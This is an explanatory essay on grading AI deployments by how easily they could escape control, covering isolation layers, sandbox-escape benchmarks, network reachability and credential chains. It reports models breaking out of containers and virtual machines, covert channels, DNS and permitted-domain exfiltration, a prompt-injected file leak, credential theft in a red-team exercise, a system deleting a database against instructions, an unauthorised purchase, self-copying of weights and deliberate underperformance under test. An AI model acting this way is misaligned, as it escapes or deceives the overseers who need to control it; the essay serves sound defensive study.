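# Grading AI deployments by how easily they could slip their controls

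## What is graded: the deployment and not only the model

An AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it. To use one, a company wraps it in software, connects it to a network, perhaps gives it accounts and passwords, stores its output and puts people in charge. In AI safety, the worry that such a system might act, or keep running, where those people do not want it to and cannot stop it is usually called "loss of control". Research on this worry has concentrated on what models can do and how they tend to behave. How much the surroundings would help or hinder a model that tried to get out is a separate question, and a more practical one because operators choose the surroundings. There is no established index for grading them, so any scheme is still a proposal.

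### One model in two settings

Suppose a developer uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to build a chat assistant that does calculations by writing and running code. According to Anthropic's manual page for this feature, *Code execution tool*, the code runs in a container, a walled-off workspace on Anthropic's servers with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection. The model cannot download anything, including software packages, and it can open files only in its own workspace. Each request starts a new container unless the developer asks to reuse the earlier one, and every container expires after 30 days. To act anywhere else, the assistant would have to write code that breaks out of the container or persuade a user to do something for it.

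Now suppose another team runs the same model through Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for long jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists tasks that run for minutes or hours, network access, connections to outside tools, and sessions that keep their files and conversation history and can resume after a pause. *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the agent can also start work on a schedule, with nobody prompting it, and use outside accounts whose keys the team keeps in a digital vault. If one of those accounts is with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers by the hour, and the account's permissions allow it, the agent can rent machines. The team can interrupt a session or pause the schedule at any time, but neither step switches off a machine that the agent has already rented.

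The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, draws much the same contrast. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), while a customer-service chatbot does not.

How easily a deployment could slip its controls depends on the operator's choices, some of which are very small. For example, a single setting switches Anthropic's agents between a "limited" network mode, which opens only the addresses the operator lists, and an "unrestricted" mode, which opens nearly everything. Similarly, if the chat assistant's developer adds a tool that runs commands on the developer's own computer, the model can act there as well as in its container, even though the container's restrictions haven't changed. Anthropic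 warns that a model in this position sometimes picks the wrong tool.

The grade applies to a deployment, which is a model plus its software, tools, network, accounts, stored state and human operators in a particular setting. Changing any of these creates a different deployment, which may deserve a different grade.

### Three events that people call escape

An escape happens when a system acts, or keeps running, where its operators did not authorise it and cannot promptly stop it. Escapability is how easily a deployment would allow an escape if the model in it acted towards one. People ordinarily use "escape" more loosely, to cover at least three events that call for different defences.

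The control failure most people picture is a break through an isolation boundary, such as a container, virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or network rule meant to limit what the system can touch. Such a break may matter a great deal or hardly at all. For example, if code gets out of its container onto a machine with no network connection, and the operators unplug the machine a minute later, a boundary has failed but nothing has escaped.

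A system can also misuse access that its operators gave it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recounts two cases. In one, a coding system wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase although its user had asked only for the cheapest option, and although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying. Neither case is an escape under the definition above, because each system acted where someone had put it to work and didn't break through anything. But the same sort of access becomes a way out when it leads somewhere else, as the cloud account does. Even a flawless container doesn't help then, because the operators opened that route themselves.

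A system may also keep running when nobody can stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for such scenarios, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights. They judged that demonstration to be far from a robust ability to survive shutdown, but they wrote in February 2026, before the incidents that companies disclosed later that year.

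In a single incident, code might break out of a container, find a password, and use it to start a copy that the operators do not know about. But each of these events can happen without the others, and each comes from a different weakness: a flaw in the isolation software, a permission wider than the task needed, or a shutdown procedure that does not reach everything the system has started. A test of the container alone would find only the flaw in the isolation software.

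### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious loss of control can happen only if a model has the capabilities to undermine human control, has a propensity to use them that way, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

Capability is what the model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition from philosophers: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A capability evaluation is a test of exactly that. Propensity is how often a model does something without being told to. A model may be well able to copy files to an outside server and never do it unasked. A little probability shows where escapability fits. Over any given period, and leaving aside escapes by pure accident,

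P(escape) = P(attempt) × P(escape, given an attempt)

Propensity belongs to the first factor, together with the chance that some person orders the attempt. Escapability is the second factor.

One reason to grade the deployment separately from the model is that evidence about the deployment can be more reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now often tell a test from real use, and that in some experiments they scored below their usual level when told that a high score would bring restrictions. This makes it hard for an operator to be certain what a model tends to do. But the operator can read the list of addresses an agent may contact in a settings file, and can shorten it the same day.

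Capability is harder to set aside because it is part of the second factor. A locksmith can rate a lock without knowing whether burglars live nearby, but needs some idea of the tools they carry. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of software flaws for the main products that isolate one program from another. In the previous two years, critical flaws had been discovered in every major product they checked, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. A model can use such a flaw only if it can find it, so switching to a stronger model may make a deployment easier to escape even if nothing else changes. A grade therefore has to specify the level of model capability it assumes, and it goes out of date when the model changes.

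Propensity also matters here, because the setting affects how many chances a model gets to escape. Suppose an agent tries to escape in one run out of 10,000 (an invented figure). If it runs once a night for a year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3.6 per cent. A company that runs a thousand such agents should expect around 36 attempts in the year. A poor grade for escapability therefore doesn't settle whether to switch a system off, since that decision also depends on the model's propensity. An operator might reasonably accept an open setting for a model with a long and good record, but not for a new one.

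### From confined programs to boxed AI

The question is older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program may do its job perfectly and still leak the data to the program's owner, usually without the customer noticing. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the task of preventing a program from passing information to anyone except its caller.

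Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He thought this sufficient but quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He sorted the leaks into three classes. Some go through storage that another program can read later. Some go through legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which could carry a coded message. The rest go through covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. For instance, a program can vary how hard it works the machine, and a second program can read the message by watching the machine's performance.

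Much of this applies to an agent with tools. Lampson's rule of transitivity holds that if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, that second program must be confined too, so a container around an agent achieves little when the agent can call an unconfined service outside it. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a covert channel was impractical, he suggested limiting its capacity instead, which makes confinement a matter of degree that can be measured in bits. He reckoned that a standard form of bill could cut the leak through billing to a few bits or tens of bits. The premise of a deployment grade is in his remark that "being confined is not an intrinsic property of a program". Confinement is a constraint that someone imposes when the program runs.

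Writers on AI later considered how to contain the program itself. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that restriction. Its answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and a sufficiently clever system might use them to manipulate the reader.

Babcock and colleagues came closer to a scale by dividing containment into light, medium and heavy. Light containment uses convenient, ordinary tools like firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment costs more, but within the same order of magnitude. It includes stopping the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs, or adding independent supervision in real time. Heavy containment uses measures that researchers have strong theoretical reason to think nothing could get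 around, such as cutting the output down to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order.

This scale has a weakness as a measure of escapability, because its lower two levels sort safeguards by what researchers will tolerate. Babcock and colleagues class a reliable mechanism as medium while it is incompatible with the researchers' preferred software. If someone fixed the incompatibility, the mechanism could drop to light without becoming any weaker. They also had in mind a laboratory, which can at least be physically disconnected from the internet, and they regarded containment as a way to test unsafe systems until better methods arrived. Customers pay for a commercial agent, by contrast, because it can reach other systems, so its operators have to decide how much access to allow and can seldom isolate it fully.

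### The Loss of Control Playbook

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the report by Stix and colleagues that contains the database and purchase cases, is a more recent attempt to distinguish degrees of lost control. It comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour. Stix and colleagues began with existing definitions and found that they conflict. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and a shopping agent that ignores its user arguably meets that definition already. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a much stricter definition, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

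So they turned to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these 12 on two axes: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the picture they derived three degrees:

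| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and costly to contain but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion figure is a threshold from 2011, adjusted for inflation, that the US Department of Homeland Security used to mark a national-level event. Stix and colleagues classify the deleted database and the unwanted purchase as Deviation, which they do not count as loss of control.

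The two axes promise more than the data can deliver. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, and every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal. In practice the scale has one dimension, the logarithm of economic loss:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The divisor is set so that a loss of $550 trillion, the paper's figure for extinction, scores 100. On this scale $1.4 billion scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. More importantly for escapability, the degrees measure how bad things get after control is lost. One deployment might be very easy to escape but capable of only slight damage, while another is almost sealed but would be disastrous if it failed. An operator could not learn from the degrees which was easier to escape.

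Stix and colleagues set aside capability and propensity because they found no agreement on which capabilities matter for loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Researchers disagree, for example, on whether a system would strictly need to be able to copy itself. The *Playbook*'s practical advice therefore concentrates on what people can change from outside the model. Deployment context covers both what a system is used for and the environment it is used in. Transcribing old documents for an army is a different context from helping it select targets. Affordances are the resources and openings a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the means to create cloud accounts. Permissions are what it may do with them. A system might be technically able to read a social media site but not be permitted to post there.

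For each affordance, Stix and colleagues advise operators to ask whether the task really needs it and what else it would make possible. For permissions, they recommend the security principle of least privilege, which means granting only what the task requires. This advice is sensible and operators can follow it now, but it does not produce a score for comparing deployments. They also expect it to become less effective over time, because commercial and strategic pressure will push operators to grant wider access, and more advanced systems may persuade people to grant it or find their own way around the limits. Whether a system can get around the limits depends on its capability, which the framework was designed to avoid relying on.

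A grade needs features that someone can inspect separately, and five are good candidates. Network access is the set of other systems the deployment can reach, directly or through intermediate steps, and the strength of the boundary meant to limit that reach. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it use accounts and services, and they largely determine how much damage it could do. Persistence, defined more narrowly than in the *Playbook*, is continued operation or influence after the end of a session, a reset or an attempted shutdown. Replication is setting up a working copy of the system on other computing resources. Human dependence is how much the system needs people's approval, money, identity or labour to keep acting.

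## Network access and the strength of the isolation

An assessor grading network access has to check which connections operators leave open and how well the barriers block the rest.

### What each layer stops

Operators usually combine several barriers, which differ mainly in how much of the host (the real machine) the agent can still access. The most important part the agent and host can share is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every program's requests for memory, files and devices. If they share a kernel, one serious flaw in it can give the agent control of the whole machine.

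| Layer | What it stops | What the agent still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Chosen actions by one program, such as writing outside a folder | The kernel and often most files |
| Container | Seeing the machine's other programs, files and networks | The kernel |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel, because the virtual machine runs its own | The processor, the memory chips, the software that divides them up (the hypervisor) and imitation devices such as a network card |
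| Network rules | Traffic to addresses the operator has not approved | Everything on the machine itself |

Some products fall between these rows. gVisor puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. Firecracker is a "microVM", a virtual machine with as few emulated devices as possible, which leaves less code that could contain a flaw.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of self-spreading agents, ran all its agents in virtual machines and explains why the alternatives were inadequate. Containers share the host's kernel, access controls run at the same privilege level as the program they restrict, and network rules alone don't protect memory or devices.

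### SandboxEscapeBench

The fullest public test of containers is in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It uses 18 scenarios, each with a deliberately planted weakness. Four are in the orchestration layer, the software that manages many containers at once. Eight are in the runtime, which starts and configures each container, and six are in the kernel. The weaknesses include careless settings, excessive privileges and flaws that developers fixed long ago.

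To test escapes safely, Marchand and colleagues put each container inside a virtual machine and left a text file, the "flag", on the virtual machine outside the container. A model succeeds if it submits the exact text of the flag, and it is still inside the virtual machine when it does. The model has a command line, a network connection and, in most scenarios, full administrator rights within the container. It is told that its goal is to get out, but not which weakness is there. An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two more experts checked the ratings.

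The first round covered nine models, with five attempts per scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | What it takes | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Using an obvious misconfiguration | High |
| 2 | 3 | A well-known technique and a little searching | High |
| 3 | 7 | Knowledge of a specific flaw, or several steps | 40% |
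| 4 | 2 | Research into a complex flaw | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | Deep understanding of the kernel or runtime | 0% |

Smaller models managed the simplest escapes, but their success rate dropped quickly as the escapes got harder. Across all scenarios, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5 and 16 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download.

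GPT-5.2 scored 27 per cent, against 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Another possible reason is that the model was sometimes unwilling to continue. In their transcripts, it stopped working before its budget ran out in 92 per cent of its failures, and it wrote something that looked like a refusal in nearly half its attempts. The score therefore probably reflects both ability and willingness, and an assessor who treated it as a measure of capability alone might overestimate how secure a container is.

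Many attempts cost about a dollar. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of percentage points. Repeated attempts help too. If a model has probability p of getting out in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one escape in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 40 per cent, five attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, for around five dollars. The real figure could be lower, because the 40 per cent may be an average of scenarios the model always solves and others it never solves. But a grade based on one short attempt will still be too favourable for an agent that runs all night.

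Marchand and colleagues also tried telling the models which weakness was present. With larger budgets, this roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5, so an operator cannot rely on keeping the configuration secret.

During development, models also found four ways out that nobody had planted. Two used default login details on the outer virtual machine, which the researchers had meant to be the secure part. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) concludes from problems like this one that a test environment must be more secure than the thing under test, because otherwise the agent may find it easier to attack the environment.

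The results went out of date within about two months. Marchand and colleagues reran the test on four newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. The sandbox crashed in all of Mythos Preview's 14 failed attempts, usually because the model broke it while trying to get out. Some of the improvement is due to the token budget, which was 40 times larger than before, but Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same budget and each failed at least 30 times.

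The benchmark measures only part of what a grade needs. Leaving aside combinations of flaws, the chance that a model breaks out of a container is roughly

P(a usable weakness exists) × P(the model finds and uses it, if it exists)

The researchers planted a known weakness every time, so the first factor was always one and they measured only the second. The first factor may be much smaller for a carefully configured, up-to-date container, but the benchmark doesn't estimate it. The benchmark also had no monitoring and didn't cover escapes from virtual machines. Scoring is pass or fail, so a model that stops one step short of the flag scores the same as one that makes no progress, and a crash that would bring down a real service counts as an ordinary failure.

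The public scenarios can't be used to rank the strongest models either, now that one model has solved them all. They do support a simple grading rule, which is to assume that a strong model can escape any container with a common misconfiguration or an old unpatched flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, already advises against relying on a standard container alone. Its bare minimum is a hypervisor with the container inside it.

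The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks a testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. This is closer to inspecting a deployment than the other tests are, but it covers only one kind of software.

### Virtual machines under attack

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a demanding test, in August 2026, of the advice to use a virtual machine. An engineer at the security firm asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of the sort of virtual machine the engineer normally used for isolation. The test had three rounds, each with a better-maintained machine than the last.

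In the first escape, the agent used a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. Its attack crashed the host instead of reading the target file, but the engineer counted it as an escape because a little more work would probably have made the attack succeed. After a full update, the agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of the operating system. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours, found several flaws that nobody had reported, and combined them to escape a third time.

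Security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the conclusions in September, and his own verdict in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) was "It won't work". The test supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because the agent ran outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, so it could examine the host in ways that a confined agent could not. The engineer had also switched off some of the host's processor protections and restarted the machine whenever the agent crashed it. An alert operator would have treated those crashes as an alarm. More importantly, the same agent attacked Firecracker and crashed the machine without getting out. Trail of Bits thinks that it might have succeeded with more time, but calls Firecracker a substantially harder target.

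Much of the difference is in how many features each product has. One flaw in the third escape was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed, according to a maintainer quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post. An operator can remove features like that without losing anything.

Stronger products have since been breached. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that the cloud company Vercel had confirmed a full escape from a virtual machine to administrator rights on the host, a month after Firecracker had withstood a similar test. Later that month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to try to break its own containment. These attempts included escapes from hardened virtual machines.

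Some researchers still accept these barriers as a working assumption. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a proposal for fairer tests of coding agents, acknowledges that agents have escaped containers and found new flaws in virtual machines, but assumes that new programmes that use AI to find and fix flaws will get them patched. That may be reasonable for a benchmark score, but a deployment grade also needs to consider whether the patches have reached the machine. In Trail of Bits' second round, the fixes existed, but the engineer's fully updated machine did not have them.

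### What "no internet access" can mean

An operator who says an agent has no internet access usually means that it cannot open a web page directly, which leaves several other routes to the internet.

An agent in an "offline" test may still be able to reach the internet through the model that drives it. The agent has to exchange messages with that model, which normally runs on a server with an internet connection. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* reports that publicly available models fetched web content through this link, in a set-up that testing frameworks commonly use. The company disclosed the problem, and several frameworks have since fixed it.

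Supporting services can also give an agent a way out. Almost every network has a DNS server, which turns website names into numeric addresses, and most companies run services that collect logs and performance figures. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September after an agent used a misconfigured DNS server to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then moved this training to an environment with no live internet. When OpenAI's agents attacked its defences, they found other misconfigurations that let blocked requests through, and internal services that could be made to fetch outside addresses. One of these tests assumed that the attacker already controlled a host machine, so it shows what could follow an escape but is weak evidence of how likely one is.

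In another of OpenAI's tests, two agents in separate microVMs exchanged secrets without a network connection or a shared file, by using timing differences in the processor's memory cache. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. OpenAI had asked the agents to find one, and the channel led only to another agent on the same hardware. Such a channel would matter to an operator relying on the agents being unable to coordinate.

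The filter can also fail. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel's sandbox that could let an agent send data outside the approved networks. Such a flaw can let data out even when the operator has chosen the approved destinations well.

"No internet access" may mean that the agent has no direct connection, that no permitted service will fetch things for it, or that it would stay cut off even if one of those services failed. Each claim is stronger than the one before and takes more work to check.

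### Anthropic's three patterns and the permitted domain

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a different isolation arrangement for each of three products and reports what had gone wrong. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers that lasts only for the session. Claude Code, a programming tool, runs in a process sandbox on the user's computer. It can read files there, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network connection by default. Claude Cowork, for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. It can access the folder the user chose, but the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

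The strength of the isolation depends partly on who is supervising. Anthropic expects a programmer to understand most of Claude Code's commands, but does not expect this of an office worker, so Cowork has a firmer boundary, a virtual machine. However, the security software that companies install to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

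An outside researcher showed that Cowork could leak a user's files without any break in its virtual machine. A malicious file in the user's folder carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of approved destinations, as the product cannot work without them.

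Anthropic concluded that it had misunderstood its list of permitted domains (website addresses). It had treated the list as a set of places Claude could contact, but permitting a domain also permits every function that someone can reach through it. Here, one of those functions was uploading files to any customer's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carried the virtual machine's own session token (a temporary pass), which limited use of the domain to one account.

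An operator may permit a code-sharing site so that an agent can download libraries, but the site may also let visitors publish files or run programs on its machines. A list of three permitted domains can therefore give the agent more access than a list of thirty.

Anthropic also reports that its hypervisors and gVisor had been dependable, and that the part that failed was the filter it wrote itself. The tests in August and October make the claim of dependability look less reassuring, at least for virtual machines under determined attack. The claim about the filter is still accurate, because the upload needed only a permission that was wider than anyone had noticed, not a software flaw.

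### Reachability as a graph search

To find out what a list of permissions really grants, an assessor can draw the deployment as a graph. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from system u to system v if whoever controls u can get v to act on a request. Reachability is then the set of all points that someone can get to by following arrows from the agent. If s is the agent, the search runs in rounds:

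R₀ = {s}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ together with every v that has an arrow from some u in Rₖ

The search stops when a round adds nothing new.

Suppose an agent is allowed to contact only one address, a server that supplies software packages and downloads them from the public internet on request. The first round of the search adds this server, and the second adds the internet. The agent is therefore two steps from the internet, even though its settings file lists only the package server.

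That answer is too coarse, because requesting a named package from a server gives an agent much less access than browsing the web. It is more useful to label each arrow with what it can carry and run the search twice, first assuming that every service does only what its designers intended, and then assuming that the agent has taken over the package server and can use all of the server's connections.

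| How the package server is set up | Reach if it works as intended | Reach if the agent takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| Can contact any address | Named packages from the internet | The whole internet |
| A separate firewall limits it to one public package site | Named packages from that site | Every function of that site |
| Holds a fixed set of packages and cannot connect outwards | The packages on the server | The server only |

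The three rows differ in the server's connections, which a different team may manage. The agent's own settings are identical in all three, so an assessor who read only those would give them the same grade. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts how OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in 2026 through unknown flaws in a package server, their only permitted way out.

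The third row also has a drawback. Its isolation slows the work, because whenever the agent needs a new package, a person has to check it and add it to the server.

### What a snapshot misses

Connections also change over time. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, argues that operators should base a system's containment on the paths that can exist rather than the ones they observed when they checked.

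If a network's links change over time, an operator who inspects it at one moment can miss a route between computers that are meant to be kept apart. For example, an operator might want to separate computers 0 and 1 from computers 2 and 3. At even steps the live links are 0–1 and 2–3, so an operator who inspects then finds nothing to block. At odd steps the live links are 0–2 and 1–3, which both connect the two sides. A program on computer 0 can therefore move to 1 at an even step and to 3 at the next.

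Suppose an agent's network opens for one hour each night to install updates. A check at a random hour has a 23 in 24 chance of finding it closed, and a six-hour watch starting at a random time would miss the opening three times out of four. More generally, suppose that A links across the isolation boundary are always open, and that R more open during one step in every T. Most inspections find only A links, but permanent isolation requires blocking all A + R. If the operator watches for w steps in a row, starting at random, the chance of seeing the extra links is w/T, up to a maximum of one.

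Takashita's most extreme figures come from a simulated network of 16,384 computers whose links rotate on a schedule. The network looks divided 93 per cent of the time, but an operator would have to block 8,192 links to keep it divided. The effect was much smaller in his records of the real internet, where two years of rewiring at most doubled the number of links to block, compared with a typical single day. A snapshot is badly misleading mainly when access opens and closes by design, as it does with scheduled jobs and temporary permissions.

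His inventory of a commercial coding agent gives mixed support to the argument about time. Only 43 of the agent's 143 tools were visible at the start of the session, but those 43 already covered all ten of the effects he was tracking, such as starting a program or contacting a person, because one of them was a command line. He also worked out that if an operator removed every tool named for a given effect except the command line, five of the ten effects would still be available. The other five would be blocked because the command line lacked the necessary credentials. The inventory covered a single session, and the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions.

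The evidence on tracing paths through code is better. Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application that was supposed to keep its AI component away from certain actions, such as placing orders. The application's existing safeguard searched one file for forbidden words and caught two of the holes. A program that traced which functions could call which others caught all eight. However, he wrote both the program and the application, and he chose the holes. When he tried the program on a second application, it first reported three routes to a sensitive function when there were 11, because it overlooked two features of the programming language that the first application did not use.

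A reachability search includes paths that a permission check would block in practice, and it misses any path that is not on the map, including any that relies on an undiscovered flaw. Missed paths are the more dangerous error, which is a reason to repeat the search assuming that one barrier has failed.

### What an assessor could record

A record of a deployment's network access could start with the permitted destinations, including those operators tend to forget: the model's own server, DNS, logging and software updates. If a connection opens only at certain times, the record should give the schedule, because an inspection is likely to miss the connection.

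For each destination, the assessor would then record what the agent can do there, especially whether it can fetch other addresses, store files that outsiders can read, run programs, or open new accounts. The assessor would also record whether the permission covers the whole service or a single account on it, since Cowork's original and repaired filters differed in this respect. From these notes, the assessor would list what the agent could reach by running two reachability searches, one with everything working and one with each service compromised in turn.

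Finally, the assessor would count the barriers on each path, treating two barriers as separate only if breaking one leaves the other intact. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Both would fail in 1 in 10,000 cases if they were independent, but the chance may be close to 1 in 100 if they depend on the same kernel, because one flaw can defeat both. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but Anthropic explains that only two are enforced from outside the virtual machine's own kernel. An agent that gained full control inside the virtual machine could switch off the other four, so those four should count as one. OpenAI has rebuilt its research network on a similar principle. SecurityWeek reports that breaking into one workload there should no longer be enough by itself to reach the internet or the company's internal networks.

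The assessor should record when each barrier was last updated, how long a published fix usually takes to reach it, and the strongest model tested against it. If the assessor cannot find out whether two barriers share a component, it is more cautious to count them as one.

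## Credentials and permissions

An agent that can reach a service often can't do much there without a credential, such as a password or key. It normally needs one to read a mailbox, change a database or rent a computer. Once the agent presents the credential, the service carries out its requests as if the account's owner had made them.

Some services don't check credentials. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live MCP servers and found that 40.55 per cent exposed their tools without any login. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools, in a pool of 640 servers, that advertised the ability to run system commands and required no credential. An agent that can reach such a server over the network can use its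 tools, so an assessor should treat the agent as if it held the server's credential.

One credential often gives access to others. A mailbox receives password-reset links, a code repository may contain old keys, and an administrator's account can create new credentials. Personal computers are especially likely to expose credentials. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that many agent "skills" (add-on packages of instructions and code) run directly on the user's machine and can read everything their host program can, including files of cloud keys. Security researchers call this inherited access "ambient authority".

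Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520, about 3 per cent, leaked credentials. Among the accidental faults, 73.5 per cent came from debugging code that printed a credential. Agent software passes printed output to the model, so the credential ends up in the model's input.

### Scope, lifetime and revocation

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. For a credential, this depends on its scope (which actions it permits, on which resources), its lifetime (how long it works), and how quickly someone can revoke it before it expires.

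A credential's lifetime is its easiest property to quantify. If someone copies a credential at a random moment during its lifetime T, the copy works for T/2 on average. A key that operators replace every 90 days gives a thief about 45 days of access, while a one-hour token gives about 30 minutes. Short lifetimes help much less if the agent can fetch a new token whenever the old one expires, so an assessor also needs to know what issues the tokens and on what conditions.

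Revoking a credential means cancelling it at the service that issued it. Deleting the file that contained it is not enough. Chen and colleagues found that developers had removed credentials from 107 skill repositories, but the credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories.

A theft at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, shows how much these properties matter. In March 2026 an outside attacker took a key from a cloud machine that one of METR's researchers had set up, after a flaw in the researcher's app silently disabled its login page. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information. But the key had no spending limit, and over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. An AI agent with the same key would have had the same access and no spending limit. The attacker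 had also added a second key for getting back into the machine, so cancelling the stolen one would not have been enough. METR stopped the machine, revoked all of the researcher's access and replaced every credential stored there.

### Counting what a credential exposes

To measure exposure, an assessor can start by listing every credential the agent holds or can read, including those in files, logs and messages. The next step is to look inside whatever those credentials unlock, add any further credentials found there, and repeat until nothing new appears:

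C₀ = the credentials the agent holds or can read at the start

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ together with every credential that a holder of Cₖ could read, reset or create

This has the same form as the reachability search for networks. Each round uses the whole set because some accounts need two things at once, such as a password and a code sent to a mailbox.

Suppose a company gives an agent a read-only token for its code repository so the agent can answer questions about the software. The company has three other relevant accounts.

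| Round | Credential added | Where it was | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Read-only code token | Given to the agent | Reading the company's code |
| 1 | Build account password | An old settings file in the code | Building software and reading the build settings |
| 2 | Backup account key | The build settings | Reading every backup |
| 3 | Administrator key | A backup of an office server | Creating, changing or deleting any account |
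| 4 | None | | |

The agent's permissions page would list one read-only token, which can't change the code. The agent could still reach the administrator account, because each step in the chain leading to it requires only read access.

The same calculation shows which repair is most useful. If the company changes the build password, the copy in the old file stops working and exposure falls from four accounts to one. If the company only keeps the administrator key out of its backups, exposure falls to three. A count of accounts is a crude measure, so an assessor should also record the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with all of those accounts.

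The answer can only be as accurate as the inventory. Of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found, 76.3 per cent were visible only to someone who read a skill's written instructions together with its code, so a scan for text that looks like a key would miss many of them. The inventory also has to be checked against the network map, because a key is useless to an agent that can neither reach the service it opens nor pass the key to someone who can.

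### Anthropic's exercise of February 2026

In an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with harmful instructions. The request looked like a colleague asking for help, and the prompt to paste in read like a routine task. One of the prompt's set-up steps told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

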